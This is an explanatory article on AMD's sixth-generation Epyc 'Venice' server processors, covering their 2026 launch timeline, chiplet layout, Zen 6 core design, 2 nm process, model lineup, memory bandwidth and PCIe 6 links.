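# AMD's Zen 6 Epyc "Venice" server processors

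## What Venice is and how it came to market

Venice is the codename for the sixth generation of Epyc, the line of server processors from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a Californian chip designer. AMD sells the chips as the Epyc 9006 series. On 10 November 2026 it announced that the first models, which fit its large SP7 socket, were generally available. *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors* (Gibson, 2026) reported that all the leading server makers were shipping systems and that cloud services from Microsoft and Oracle would follow soon.

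The largest Venice model, the Epyc 9996, has 256 cores and runs 512 threads. That is a third more of each than the largest processor of the preceding generation, Turin, which has 192 cores and runs 384 threads, according to the footnotes of AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release from its July launch event. Venice's cores use a new design, Zen 6, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on N2, its 2 nm-class process. Like earlier Epyc chips, they execute x86 instructions, as Intel's processors do, so most existing server software runs on them without changes.

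### What a server processor does

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. It may hold a shop's stock database, deliver web pages or run the virtual machines that a cloud company rents out. Its central processing unit, or CPU, runs the operating system and the programs. The CPU's cores suit varied work, especially code with many decisions, where the next step depends on the result of the last.

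A graphics processing unit, or GPU, contains thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This design works well for the large matrix multiplications inside an AI model but poorly for database queries, because they consist mostly of lookups, comparisons and branches.

An AI server needs both CPUs and GPUs. The host CPU works alongside the GPUs, preparing data, coordinating execution and managing communication with them (Peddie, 2026, *AMD extends Epyc across AI infrastructure*). Helios, AMD's own rack of AI hardware, has 18 Venice processors and 72 GPUs, or one CPU for every four GPUs.

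AMD also sees the chip being used in ordinary business servers, for databases, storage and applications, and for what it calls the agent sandbox. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling on other programs as it goes, and a sandbox is the closed-off environment in which those programs run. The model's arithmetic happens on the GPU, but AMD's *Agentic AI Brings New Attention to CPUs in the AI Data Center* assigns tool calls, requests to other software and memory queries to the CPU. AMD has built much of its sales case for Venice on the agent sandbox.

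### Cores, threads and clock speed

A core is a complete unit that executes instructions, so a processor with 256 cores can work on 256 streams of instructions at once, each on its own core. A socket is the mount on the circuit board that holds one processor. Many servers have two sockets, and a two-socket Venice server can have 512 cores.

Each Venice core can also run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. This technique, called simultaneous multithreading, helps because a core spends much of its time waiting for data. While one thread waits, the other can use the idle circuits. Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports AMD's estimate that the gain is 30 to 50 percent for the Python code that agents write in quantity, which stalls and branches often. By that estimate, 256 cores running 512 threads do the work of roughly 330 to 380 cores running one thread each. Programs that already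 keep a core busy gain less.

The speed of a single core is its clock speed multiplied by its instructions per clock, or IPC. Clock speed, in gigahertz, is how many billion cycles the core goes through each second, and IPC is how many instructions it completes per cycle on average. A core that averages three instructions per cycle at 4 GHz completes 12 billion instructions a second, and raising either number by a tenth raises that total by a tenth. IPC varies with the program, so a single IPC figure for a processor is an average over a chosen set of programs.

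IPC also depends heavily on cache, a small, fast memory on the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading data from the nearest cache takes a core a few cycles, while reading it from the main memory modules can take hundreds.

Designers have to trade core count against clock speed because all the cores in a package share the same power and heat limits. Among AMD's SP7 models, the 96-core versions have the highest top clock speed, 5.3 GHz, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026). AMD's *Five Ways the CPU Is Driving Agentic AI* recommends high-frequency models where each task must finish quickly, and high core counts where many agents run at once.

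Extra cores speed up a job only if it can be divided among them. If a company has 1,536 independent log files to compress, and each takes one core one minute, a 192-core Turin compresses them in eight one-minute batches. A 256-core Venice needs six, even if its cores are no faster. But a simulation of 60 one-minute steps, each needing the result of the step before, would take an hour on either processor, because the steps must run one at a time. Only a faster core would help, through a higher clock speed, better IPC or a larger cache.

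Most real programs fall somewhere between. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer science, gives the limit. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A job that is 95 percent parallel runs about 18.2 times as fast on 192 cores as on one core, and about 18.6 times as fast on 256 cores. Adding a third more cores makes it only about 2 percent faster, because the 5 percent of the job that must run sequentially already takes up nearly all the time.

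Servers largely escape this limit because they rarely run only one job. A cloud machine may run unrelated programs for hundreds of customers, and p is then close to 1 for the machine as a whole. Rafael Dietrich, who plans CPU and storage capacity at OpenAI, told EconoTimes that with more cores, AI researchers can split the preparation of a dataset into parallel jobs, provided there is enough memory to support each one. The log-file example also assumes enough memory, since adding cores does little if all 256 are waiting on the same memory.

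### From first samples to general availability

AMD disclosed Venice's main figures almost a year and a half before anyone could place an ordinary order. At its Advancing AI event in June 2025, it announced a processor with up to 256 cores and up to 70 percent more performance than Turin. Tom's Hardware's *AMD EPYC Venice boasts 256 cores and bandwidth galore* noted that AMD did not name the workloads behind that percentage. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said at the event that "we just got 'Venice' back in the labs". At this stage, which engineers call first silicon, the factory has made working samples and the designer is starting to look for faults, so any performance figure is partly a projection.

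On AMD's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Su told investors that Venice was on track to launch in 2026. Wccftech reported from the same call that several partners already had their first Venice platforms running.

Three events followed in 2026, and they mean different things.

On 21 May, AMD (2026) announced that TSMC had begun ramping production of Venice in Taiwan, moving from sample quantities to quantities for sale. AMD called Venice the first high-performance computing product to reach this stage on TSMC's 2 nm process. It also plans to add production at TSMC's plant in Arizona but has not given a date. Chips from the ramp can reach customers only after the wafers are finished and the chips are packaged and tested.

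AMD launched Venice on 23 July at its 2026 Advancing AI event in San Francisco. It said in its press release that it was "launching" sixth-generation Epyc that day, but also that Meta was still validating Venice platforms in its laboratories. A day later, the Taiwanese server maker Giga Computing (2026) said its SP7 systems would ship "on day one along with AMD in November 2026", and its systems for the smaller SP8 socket in March 2027.

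The SP7 models became generally available on 10 November, having previously gone only to selected partners. AMD afterwards published a newsroom notice titled "AMD EPYC 9006 SP7-Based Platforms Are Shipping".

Nine weeks passed between the announced ramp and the launch, and almost sixteen more between the launch and general availability. Part of the gap was spent turning the processor into a server that a business will trust. In a white paper on the Epyc 9006 architecture, AMD (2026) lists what a mature server platform requires, including validated firmware, operating system support, qualification of each manufacturer's systems, and tests that memory and other devices work together. Little of this can be finished before the chip is final.

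Specifications can also change during that time. In July AMD gave the highest clock speed for the SP7 models as 5 GHz, but by November the figure was 5.3 GHz. Performance claims from the two dates may assume different clock speeds, so they may not be directly comparable.

News reports often used "launch" for different events, so they give two launch dates without disagreeing about the facts. StorageReview's *Giga Computing Debuts Its First EPYC 9006 Servers*, written about AMD's July event, refers to "AMD's November 2026 launch". On 30 September, Andreadis (2026), in *AMD Zen 6 EPYC 9006 'Venice' CPU models and pricing detailed*, described the specifications and prices as appearing ahead of the launch, although AMD had declared the chips launched ten weeks earlier. The British retailer Scan was more careful, writing of the July event that AMD had "formally announced its forthcoming range".

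The habit may come from earlier generations, for which launch and general availability could fall on the same day. AMD launched Turin on 10 October 2024 and stated that the entire lineup was available that day, with support from the large server makers and cloud providers (AMD, 2024). Venice reached general availability 25 months later, with only part of its lineup.

A cloud company may first offer a new machine type as a preview, which lets customers try it before the company commits to a full service. On 10 November, Microsoft's Venice machines were in preview and Oracle's were still to come, and neither company had given a date for general availability. AMD's announcement covered the processors and the servers that contain them, but customers who rent computing by the hour could not yet count on getting a Venice machine.

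AMD also announced the Epyc Embedded 9006 on 10 November, a version of the SP7 processors for equipment such as firewalls, storage controllers and hardware testers. Peddie found six configurations in the preliminary product brief, with 64 to 256 cores. AMD promises seven years of product longevity, which matters to manufacturers who design a processor into a device and sell that device for years.

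### What had not shipped by December 2026

The Epyc 9006 name covers four families of server processor, and only the SP7 family had reached general availability by early December 2026. Amir (2026) noted in July, in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, that the full range would not ship until 2027.

| Family | What sets it apart | Main use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
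| 9006 SP7 | Up to 256 cores | Agent sandboxes, AI host nodes, large cloud servers | Generally available since 10 November |
| 9006 SP8 | 8 to 128 cores, smaller socket | Business servers, edge sites, racks with limited power | First systems planned for March 2027 |
| 9006X | 96 cores with a very large cache | Simulation, engineering, large-scale analytics | Due in 2027 |
| 9006 LP ("Verano") | Low-power LPDDR memory | Host CPU for later AI racks | Due in 2027 |

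For many businesses, the SP8 models matter more than the 256-core flagship. A company that runs a few databases and some virtual machines has little use for 512 threads in one socket. AMD designed SP8 for smaller clusters, remote sites and racks with a tight power limit. Giga Computing has given a date of March 2027 for its SP8 systems, but that is only one manufacturer's plan. Until SP8 systems arrive, a buyer who wants Zen 6 cores has to buy the larger and more demanding SP7 platform or wait.

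The 9006X, also called Venice-X, is for programs that repeatedly use the same large body of data. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD's Venice-X CPU launches in 2027 with 1152 MB of 3D V-Cache* that it has 96 cores and a boost clock of 5.15 GHz. Each core has 12 MB of cache, which AMD says is three times the amount per core in the standard SP7 models. Roach also notes that the core count and cache size match those of Genoa-X, AMD's large-cache Epyc from two generations earlier, so the improvement has to come from faster cores and the platform around them. Venice-X suits customers whose jobs spend their time waiting on memory, because another 160 cores would mostly be waiting too.

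Verano, which AMD has renamed the 9006 LP, has a narrower purpose as a host CPU for racks full of GPUs. It uses LPDDR, a low-power type of memory common in phones and laptops. AMD intends it for Helios 500, the successor to the Helios rack, alongside a generation of GPUs scheduled for 2027. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch*, reported AMD's confirmation that both Verano and Venice-X would launch in 2027. AMD can launch chips months before they are generally available, as it did with the SP7 models, so it is unclear when customers will be able to buy either one. The next core design, Zen 7, is due in 2028.

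## How the processor is built: cores, chiplets and the 2 nm process

The Epyc 9996 consists of ten chips in one package. Eight are core complex dies, or CCDs, each with 32 active Zen 6c cores that share 128 MB of level-3 (L3) cache. Together they provide 256 cores and the 1,024 MB of L3 cache listed on AMD's product page. The other two chips are I/O dies, the large pair visible in photographs in *AMD's Zen 6 EPYC Venice Pictured as a 256-Core Monster* (Mujtaba, 2026). They carry traffic between the CCDs and connect them to memory modules and to devices such as network cards and GPUs. *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a total of 203 billion transistors.

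Turin had a similar layout, but with more, smaller chiplets around a single I/O die. Both generations have two kinds of CCD, one with standard cores and one with denser cores. The core counts below come from Rißka's article *Epyc mit Zen 6* on the German site ComputerBase, and Turin's cache sizes come from an AMD architecture overview (2025).

| CCD type | Cores per CCD | Shared L3 | L3 per core | Most CCDs in a package | Most cores |
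|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 5 (Turin) | 8 | 32 MB | 4 MB | 16 | 128 |
| Zen 5c (Turin) | 16 | 32 MB | 2 MB | 12 | 192 |
| Zen 6 (Venice) | 12 | 48 MB | 4 MB | 8 | 96 |
| Zen 6c (Venice) | 32 | 128 MB | 4 MB | 8 | 256 |

### Why AMD splits the processor

Venice is too large to make as a single chip with ordinary chipmaking methods. Wccftech's *AMD EPYC Venice Zen 6C CPU Die Size Analyzed* estimates about 155 mm² for each Zen 6c CCD and 375 mm² for each I/O die, or nearly 2,000 mm² in all. The machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers expose at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at a time. The drawback of using several dies is that signals between them travel farther and have to leave the silicon.

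Defects are a problem well below that limit. Flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is

e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose that D is 0.2 per square centimetre, a value chosen only for illustration. About 73 percent of the 1.55 cm² CCDs would then have no defect. If the eight CCDs formed one die of 12.4 cm², only about 8 percent would. Separate CCDs also limit the damage, since a flaw costs at most 32 cores' worth of silicon, and AMD can test the dies before it puts them together.

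Each Zen 6c CCD also has a spare core. AMD told Rißka that the die has 33 cores, that products use at most 32, and that the factory can switch off any one of them. In the example above, about 23 percent of dies have exactly one defect. If the cores take up half the die's area, the spare makes half of those dies usable, raising the usable share from 73 to about 85 percent.

Spare cores are new for AMD, whose largest Turin models used every core on every CCD, but other chip designers already use them. Intel activates at most 43 of the 44 cores on one of its Xeon 6 dies, and Arm keeps two of the 70 cores in reserve on its AGI server processor. AMD's illustrations of the CCD show four rows of eight cores, so the 33rd core casts doubt on their accuracy. Rißka repeatedly asked for a corrected picture but had not received one by publication, so it is unclear how AMD arranged the cores.

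Dies with several faulty cores can still go into models with fewer cores. The 168-core Epyc 9846, for example, uses six core dies (CCDs) with only 28 active cores each.

Chiplets also let AMD build many products from a few designs. Eight Zen 6c CCDs make a 256-core processor, six make a 192-core one and four make a 128-core one. AMD can vary the ratio of cores to cache too. According to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*, the cache size of the 16-core Epyc 9176F implies that it has four Zen 6 CCDs, each with all of its cache but only four of its 12 cores active. That gives each core 12 MB of cache instead of 4 MB. The 9006X models will add more by stacking extra cache dies with the CCDs. They will have 1,152 MB of L3, or 144 MB per CCD, of which 48 MB is on the CCD itself.

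According to Rißka in *AMD Zen 6*, the two sockets use different I/O dies because each socket offers a different number of memory channels and device connections.

Keeping these connections off the CCDs saves money. The circuits that send signals out of the package have to drive long wires at fixed voltages, so they shrink much less than a core does on a newer process. On a 2 nm wafer, they would take up expensive space and gain little. Wccftech estimates that the I/O dies use N6, the TSMC process that AMD used for Turin's I/O die. Wedelek (2026), in *Rzut okiem na najnowszą mikroarchitekturę AMD Zen 6/6C*, a Polish article on AMD's November disclosures, says they use the newer N3. Wedelek's account is more credible because it followed AMD's technical briefing. Both processes are older than the one AMD uses for the cores.

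### What the split costs

When a core needs data that another core on the same CCD has just changed, it can get the data through their shared L3 cache. If the other core is on a different CCD, the request has to travel through an I/O die to the second CCD, and the data returns the same way. The request may also have to cross between the two I/O dies. On earlier Epyc processors, the round trip took several times as long as an exchange within a CCD. Moving data between dies also uses more energy than moving it within one.

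The Epyc 9996's 1,024 MB of L3 cache is split into eight separate pools, one on each CCD. A core places its data in the pool on its own CCD, so a program that runs on one CCD can use only 128 MB, even if the other seven CCDs are idle.

Larger CCDs reduce the need to move data between CCDs. For any core on a 256-core Venice, 31 of the other 255 are on the same CCD, or about 12 percent. On a 192-core Turin the figure is 15 of 191, or about 8 percent. The difference matters more when software chooses which cores run its work. A cloud company that rents out virtual machines with 32 cores each can give every machine its own Venice CCD, so the customer's threads never need to exchange data across the package. On Turin's dense model, the same virtual machine would have to span two CCDs. A database that spreads its work over all 256 Venice cores will still send a good deal of traffic through the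 I/O dies.

### Inside a Zen 6 core

AMD held back most details of the core until it presented them at an event in Las Vegas in early November 2026, as Chiappetta reported in *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled* (2026). Zen 6 and Zen 6c share a basic core, so the following description applies to both. The sizes and widths come from Wedelek.

A program that adds up the unpaid invoices in a list illustrates what each part does. For each invoice, it loads the payment status and checks it. If the customer has paid, it skips ahead. Otherwise, it loads the amount and adds it to a total.

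**Branch prediction.** A branch is an instruction that may make the program jump to another place in its code. Waiting at each branch for the data it depends on to arrive from memory would slow the core down, so a branch predictor uses the outcomes of earlier branches to predict which way the program will go. Zen 6 can predict two taken branches, meaning ones that do jump, per cycle. It also stores up to 64 return addresses, which mark where the program should resume after a subroutine finishes.

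If the forecast is wrong, the core discards the work that followed from it. A typical modern core loses about 15 cycles each time, so one that can start eight operations per cycle misses the chance to start up to 120. The predictor will usually be right if most invoices are paid, but it will be wrong about half the time if paid and unpaid invoices are equally common and in random order. The loop will then run much more slowly, even though the instructions are the same. AMD enlarged the predictor's queues, reworked its tables and shortened the delay after a wrong forecast.

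**Fetch and decode.** The core fetches up to 64 bytes of instructions per cycle from a 32 KB instruction cache. An x86 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, so the core must first find where each one begins. It then translates the instructions into simpler internal operations. To avoid repeating this work, it keeps the results in an operation cache, which AMD has enlarged to 6.75K (about 6,900) entries. The core needs to translate the invoice loop only once, and every later pass can run from the operation cache.

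**Renaming and dispatch.** The core then sends up to eight operations per cycle to the units that execute them, which is what "eight-wide" means. Most programs reach that limit only in bursts.

Before dispatch, the core renames registers, the small storage slots that hold the numbers it is working on. Zen 6 has 352 physical registers, but x86 programs can use only a few register names. Although the invoice program puts every amount in the same named register, the core can give each amount its own physical register, so it can work on many invoices at once instead of waiting for each to finish.

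A Zen 6 core carries out operations as soon as their data is ready, even if earlier ones are still waiting. A list called the reorder buffer records their original order, so the program's results are the same as if they had run in sequence. The buffer has 640 entries in Zen 6, compared with 448 in Zen 5.

At eight operations per cycle, the buffer's 640 entries fill in 80 cycles. That covers a wait for L2 cache and much of a wait for L3, but not a wait for main memory, where a read of 100 nanoseconds lasts 400 cycles at 4 GHz. The larger buffer still helps with main memory because the core can work further ahead in the program and start more reads at the same time.

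**Execution.** Six arithmetic units handle whole numbers. Two of them can multiply and three can resolve branches. Operations wait in schedulers until their inputs are ready. Zen 5 had one scheduler for arithmetic and another for calculating memory addresses. Zen 6 uses several, with 96 entries that can hold either kind of operation and 48 for arithmetic alone.

**Loads, stores and caches.** The core can handle up to four loads and two stores per cycle, in various combinations. It looks for data first in its 48 KB level-1 cache, then its own 1 MB level-2 cache, then the L3 cache it shares with the rest of the CCD, and finally main memory. In the Epyc 9996, the level-2 caches total 256 MB, in addition to the 1,024 MB of L3. AMD also lengthened the queues that track unfinished memory operations, to 80 loads and 128 stores.

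The November figures suggest that Zen 6 is closer to an evolution of Zen 5 than to a ground-up redesign. It keeps Zen 5's eight-wide dispatch, six integer arithmetic units, 48 KB level-1 data cache and 1 MB of level-2 cache per core, and enlarges most of the structures around them so that the core gets closer to its eight-operation limit more often. The rearranged schedulers are a real structural change, but the only one of that kind. Tom's Hardware's *AMD publishes first Zen 6 document detailing ground-up redesign* had read an early AMD document on performance counters as evidence of an all-new design. xpu.pub came closer in July, before AMD had disclosed the details, when it expected many incremental changes.

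The caches may matter as much to the dense core's performance as anything inside the core. A Zen 5c core shared 32 MB of L3 with 15 others, while a Zen 6c core shares 128 MB with 31 others. This doubles the L3 per core and quadruples the amount one core can use when the other cores are idle. xpu.pub guessed that about half of the IPC gain would come from changes to the core and the rest from cache and memory.

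### Vector units and new instructions

Each core has vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Zen 6 implements AVX-512, the x86 instruction set for 512-bit vectors, with circuits a full 512 bits wide. One vector can hold 16 numbers of 32 bits, 32 of 16 bits or 64 of 8 bits.

Most of the changes are for smaller number formats, which are common in AI models because the models often tolerate low precision. Zen 6 can do full arithmetic on FP16, a 16-bit format for fractional numbers. Without this support, a program has to convert the values to 32 bits first, which halves how many fit in a vector. Wedelek reports that AMD also doubled the number of pipelines for VNNI-INT8 instructions from two to four. The instructions multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add the products to running totals, which is most of the computation in a compressed AI model.

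Each core can still load only two 512-bit vectors (128 bytes) per cycle, as in Zen 5, so a program gets the full benefit of four INT8 pipelines only if it uses each number several times after loading it. Matrix multiplication does this because every entry is used in many products. Adding up a long list of numbers would gain little, since it uses each number only once.

An AMD update to GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, confirmed several more additions, according to Overclock3D's *AMD officially confirms fresh next-gen Zen 6 CPU details*. AVX512_BMM multiplies small matrices of single bits, which can speed up error-correcting codes and some cryptography. AVX_IFMA multiplies large whole numbers, which is also useful in cryptography, and AVX_NE_CONVERT converts between number formats. Zen 6 also supports FRED, which replaces the mechanism x86 processors have used for decades to switch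 between a program and the operating system.

Existing programs will run on Zen 6 unchanged, but they won't use the new instructions until someone recompiles them or updates the libraries they depend on. The larger buffers and caches help existing software straight away.

### Zen 6 against Zen 6c

Chip designers have to balance instructions per clock (IPC), clock speed, power and area, and improving one usually worsens the others. A core designed to run at 5 GHz needs faster transistors and wider spacing than one designed for 4 GHz, so the same logic takes up more area. AMD therefore lays out the same core in two ways. Zen 6 is larger to allow high clock speeds, while Zen 6c is smaller but somewhat slower.

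Eight CCDs with 12 Zen 6 cores each make 96 cores, and eight with 32 Zen 6c cores each make 256. According to the specifications AMD published in July, the fastest 96-core model can reach 5.0 GHz and the 256-core Epyc 9996 can reach 4.1 GHz. If only clock speed mattered, a single demanding thread would run about 22 percent faster on the 96-core model. With every core busy at its base clock, however, the 256-core model completes twice as many cycles per second in total, because it runs 256 cores at 2.55 GHz compared with 96 at 3.4 GHz.

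Zen 6 suits urgent single tasks and some databases and engineering programs that are licensed per core, since a company that pays for 96 licences will want each core to be as fast as possible.

Zen 6 and Zen 6c both have 4 MB of L3 cache per core, whereas Turin's dense core had less than its standard one. A program running alone on a Zen 6c CCD can use 128 MB of L3, compared with 48 MB on a Zen 6 CCD. If a program repeatedly uses the same 100 MB of data, that data would fit in L3 only on the Zen 6c CCD, so the program could finish sooner there despite the lower clock speed.

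Standard Zen 6 models of Venice have at most 96 cores, although some specification lists give 128. Rißka and xpu.pub both give 96, which follows from a maximum of eight CCDs with 12 cores each. The limit for Turin's standard cores was 128. Venice does have 128-core models, but they use Zen 6c. The Epyc 9756, for example, has 512 MB of L3 cache, which matches four Zen 6c CCDs and is not a multiple of the 48 MB on each Zen 6 CCD. AMD's model names do not clearly separate the two core types, as xpu.pub notes, so the difference is easy to miss.

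The maximum number of standard cores has dropped from 128 to 96, and the dense core has taken over that part of the range. Turin's 128-core Epyc 9755, with standard Zen 5 cores, had a base clock of 2.7 GHz and a boost clock of 4.1 GHz at 500 W. The dense-core Epyc 9756 has the same core count, L3 capacity and power limit. Its base clock is about 17 percent higher, at 3.15 GHz, and its boost clock is only slightly lower, at 4.0 GHz. Rißka observes that AMD has improved the dense cores so much that they are now the main focus.

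### What the 2 nm process changes

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate determines whether current can flow through a strip of silicon called the channel. As transistors shrink, the gate has less control over the channel, and some current leaks through even when the switch is off. From the early 2010s, chipmakers reduced this leakage by standing the channel upright as a thin fin, so that the gate could cover three of its sides. TSMC used fins through its 3 nm generation.

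N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets of silicon, called nanosheets. The gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, so the transistor leaks less and can switch reliably at a lower voltage. Designers can also adjust the current more finely, because TSMC can make nanosheets wider or narrower, whereas getting more current from a fin transistor means adding a whole fin. They can use wide sheets in the fastest circuits and narrow ones elsewhere to save power and space.

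The lower voltage is valuable because the power that a circuit uses in switching is roughly

C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance that the circuit has to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Because voltage enters as a square, cutting it by 10 percent reduces switching power by 19 percent at the same clock speed.

TSMC states that N2 offers 10 to 15 percent more speed than N3E, its mainstream 3 nm process, at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A designer can also choose some of each gain, but not both in full. TSMC also states that N2 increases density by more than 15 percent. These figures describe the same circuit made on both processes, so they don't predict the speed of a finished processor whose design has also changed.

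TSMC's comparison applies directly to Turin's dense CCDs, which used N3E. Wccftech estimates that the dense CCD grew from about 85 to 155 mm² while its core count doubled and its L3 cache quadrupled. The area per core, including its share of the cache, fell from about 5.3 to 4.8 mm², so AMD used the extra density for cache as well as cores. Turin's standard Zen 5 CCDs used an older 4 nm process, so the standard core has made a bigger jump in process technology.

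Published accounts differ on which process each CCD uses. When AMD announced the production ramp in May, it said Venice uses TSMC's 2 nm process. Wedelek writes that both core types use N2P, an improved version of N2. TechSpot's *AMD launches Zen 6 Epyc 9006 series with up to 256 cores* (2026) lists N2 for the whole series. TechPowerUp's *AMD "Zen 6" for Desktop Reportedly Pushed to Computex 2027* reports a claim from Chiphell, a Chinese hardware forum, that Venice uses N2 and only Verano uses N2P.

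All four sources agree on the 2 nm class. Some specification lists assign the standard Zen 6 CCD to a 3 nm process, but AMD's announcement doesn't support this. The mistake may come from confusion with the I/O dies, if Wedelek is right that those use N3. It is unclear whether the CCD uses N2 or N2P, because Wedelek's article and the Chiphell claim contradict each other and AMD's wording fits both. The difference matters little to buyers, who can compare the clock speeds and power limits of the finished chips.

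### The SP7 models

The table lists ten SP7 models with the clock speeds AMD gave in July. The base clock is the speed a processor should sustain when all its cores are busy, and the boost clock is the highest speed a core can reach when power and temperature allow. The layout column gives the number of CCDs and of active cores on each.

| Model | Core type | Cores | Layout | Base / boost clock (GHz) | L3 cache | Default power |
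|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | Zen 6c | 256 | 8 × 32 | 2.55 / 4.1 | 1,024 MB | 600 W |
| 9956 | Zen 6c | 256 | 8 × 32 | 1.70 / 4.1 | 1,024 MB | 400 W |
| 9966 | Zen 6c | 192 | 6 × 32 | 2.90 / 4.0 | 768 MB | 600 W |
| 9846 | Zen 6c | 168 | 6 × 28 | 2.85 / 3.7 | 768 MB | 500 W |
| 9756 | Zen 6c | 128 | 4 × 32 | 3.15 / 4.0 | 512 MB | 500 W |
| 9656 | Zen 6c | 96 | 4 × 24 | 3.05 / 3.7 | 512 MB | 400 W |
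| 9686F | Zen 6 | 96 | 8 × 12 | 3.40 / 5.0 | 384 MB | 500 W |
| 9G76 | Zen 6 | 96 | 8 × 12 | 3.40 / 4.8 | 384 MB | 500 W |
| 9586F | Zen 6 | 64 | 8 × 8 | 3.75 / 5.0 | 384 MB | 500 W |
| 9556 | Zen 6 | 64 | 8 × 8 | 2.75 / 4.3 | 384 MB | 300 W |

At least one of these clocks rose before the chips became generally available. In November AMD gave a figure of 5.3 GHz, which presumably applies to the 9686F, since that model already had the highest boost clock of the 96-core models. xpu.pub noted in July that even 5 GHz was an advance for a chip with this many cores, because no Turin model with more than 64 cores could reach it.

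Power limits explain much of the rest of the table. The 9996 and 9956 have the same cores, cache and boost clock, but the 9956 uses a third less power and has a base clock a third lower. It suits data centres that cannot cool 600 W per socket, or whose programs spend much of their time waiting for data and would gain little from a higher clock.

Turin's 192-core Epyc 9965 has a base clock of 2.25 GHz and a power limit of 500 W. Its Venice counterpart, the 192-core Epyc 9966, has a 29 percent higher base clock and twice the L3 cache, but its power limit is 20 percent higher. A company replacing one with the other would need to supply and cool another 100 W per socket.

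## Memory, connections, power and security

AMD gave Venice more memory channels than Turin and faster memory modules. The cores share memory bandwidth, so without these changes, the step from 192 cores to the Epyc 9996's 256 would have left each core with a quarter less. Venice also has faster links to other devices and a higher power limit.

### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between a processor and its memory modules each second. The data travels over channels, which are separate sets of wires that work side by side. Each channel carries 8 bytes per transfer, so the peak bandwidth is

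channels × 8 bytes × transfers per second

Venice's SP7 models have 16 memory channels. With MRDIMMs, the fastest modules they support, they run at 12,800 million transfers a second (MT/s), for a total memory bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s. With ordinary server modules (RDIMMs), they run at 8,000 MT/s, for 1,024 GB/s. AMD lists both totals on its product page. For Turin's 192-core Epyc 9965, Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists 12 channels at 6,400 MT/s, or 614 GB/s.

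| Processor and modules | Peak bandwidth | Cores | Bandwidth per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 9996, MRDIMM | 1,638 GB/s | 256 | 6.4 GB/s |
| Epyc 9996, RDIMM | 1,024 GB/s | 256 | 4.0 GB/s |
| Epyc 9965 (Turin), RDIMM | 614 GB/s | 192 | 3.2 GB/s |
| 96-core Venice, MRDIMM | 1,638 GB/s | 96 | 17.1 GB/s |

Bandwidth per core therefore doubles with MRDIMMs but rises by only a quarter with ordinary modules. Venice's cores also run faster, so the gain per clock cycle is smaller. At its base clock, a core in the 9996 can receive about 1.6 bytes per cycle from ordinary modules, compared with 1.4 bytes in the 9965, a gain of 10 percent. AMD claims that Zen 6 completes 20 percent more instructions per cycle, according to ServerNews' *AMD EPYC Venice 9006* (2026). The larger L3 cache partly compensates for this gap because cores access memory less often.

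The 9996 does not lead Intel in memory bandwidth per core. AMD's *World's Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic AI Era* gives 844.8 GB/s for Intel's Xeon 6 processors, or 6.6 GB/s per core for the 128-core model. Nvidia's Vera has up to 1.2 TB/s for 88 cores, or about 13.6 GB/s per core. Buyers whose programs need that much bandwidth per core can choose a 96-core Venice, which shares the same 16 channels among far fewer cores.

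All these figures are theoretical peaks. Memory channels lose time when they switch between reading and writing and when the memory chips refresh their contents, so programs get less bandwidth.

### How MRDIMMs work

The chips on a memory module form groups called ranks. An ordinary module sends data from one rank at a time. An MRDIMM reads two ranks at once, each at 6,400 MT/s, and a buffer on the module interleaves the two streams into one at 12,800 MT/s. The memory chips don't have to run faster. A single read doesn't finish much sooner, so MRDIMMs mainly help programs that move a lot of data at once.

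AMD left MRDIMMs out of Turin because it was waiting for JEDEC, which sets memory standards, to finish the specification, as ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC 9005 Turin Turns Transcendent Performance with 768 Threads Per Server* explained. Intel went ahead with 8,800 MT/s versions for Xeon 6. In its July slides, AMD (2026) called Venice the first processor to use MRDIMMs that follow the JEDEC standard.

The benefit of MRDIMMs varies widely between programs. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports AMD figures in which replacing ordinary modules with MRDIMMs made the weather model WRF 29 percent faster and the molecular simulator GROMACS 11 percent faster. The change raised memory bandwidth by 60 percent, so neither program was limited by bandwidth alone.

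A server needs one MRDIMM in every channel, or 16 per socket, to reach the full 1.6 TB/s, according to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. Filling only eight channels halves the peak. AMD's headline comparison with Turin used the faster MRDIMMs in the Venice system and ordinary modules in the Turin system, so a customer who buys RDIMMs for Venice may see a smaller gain.

### PCIe 6 and links to GPUs

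PCI Express, or PCIe, is the standard link between a processor and devices such as GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives. Each link is made up of lanes; a GPU usually takes 16 and a drive takes four. Venice supports PCIe 6, in which each lane carries 64 billion bits a second in each direction, twice the rate of Turin's PCIe 5. A 16-lane link therefore has a peak of 128 GB/s each way.

PCIe 6 doubles the data rate of PCIe 5 by using four voltage levels instead of two, so each signal carries two bits instead of one. The voltage on the wire doesn't have to switch more often. The levels are closer together and easier to confuse, so the standard adds error correction. Short, clean connections also matter more. Server makers had already told ServeTheHome that PCIe 5 signals were hard to carry across a server and that the cables used for longer distances added cost.

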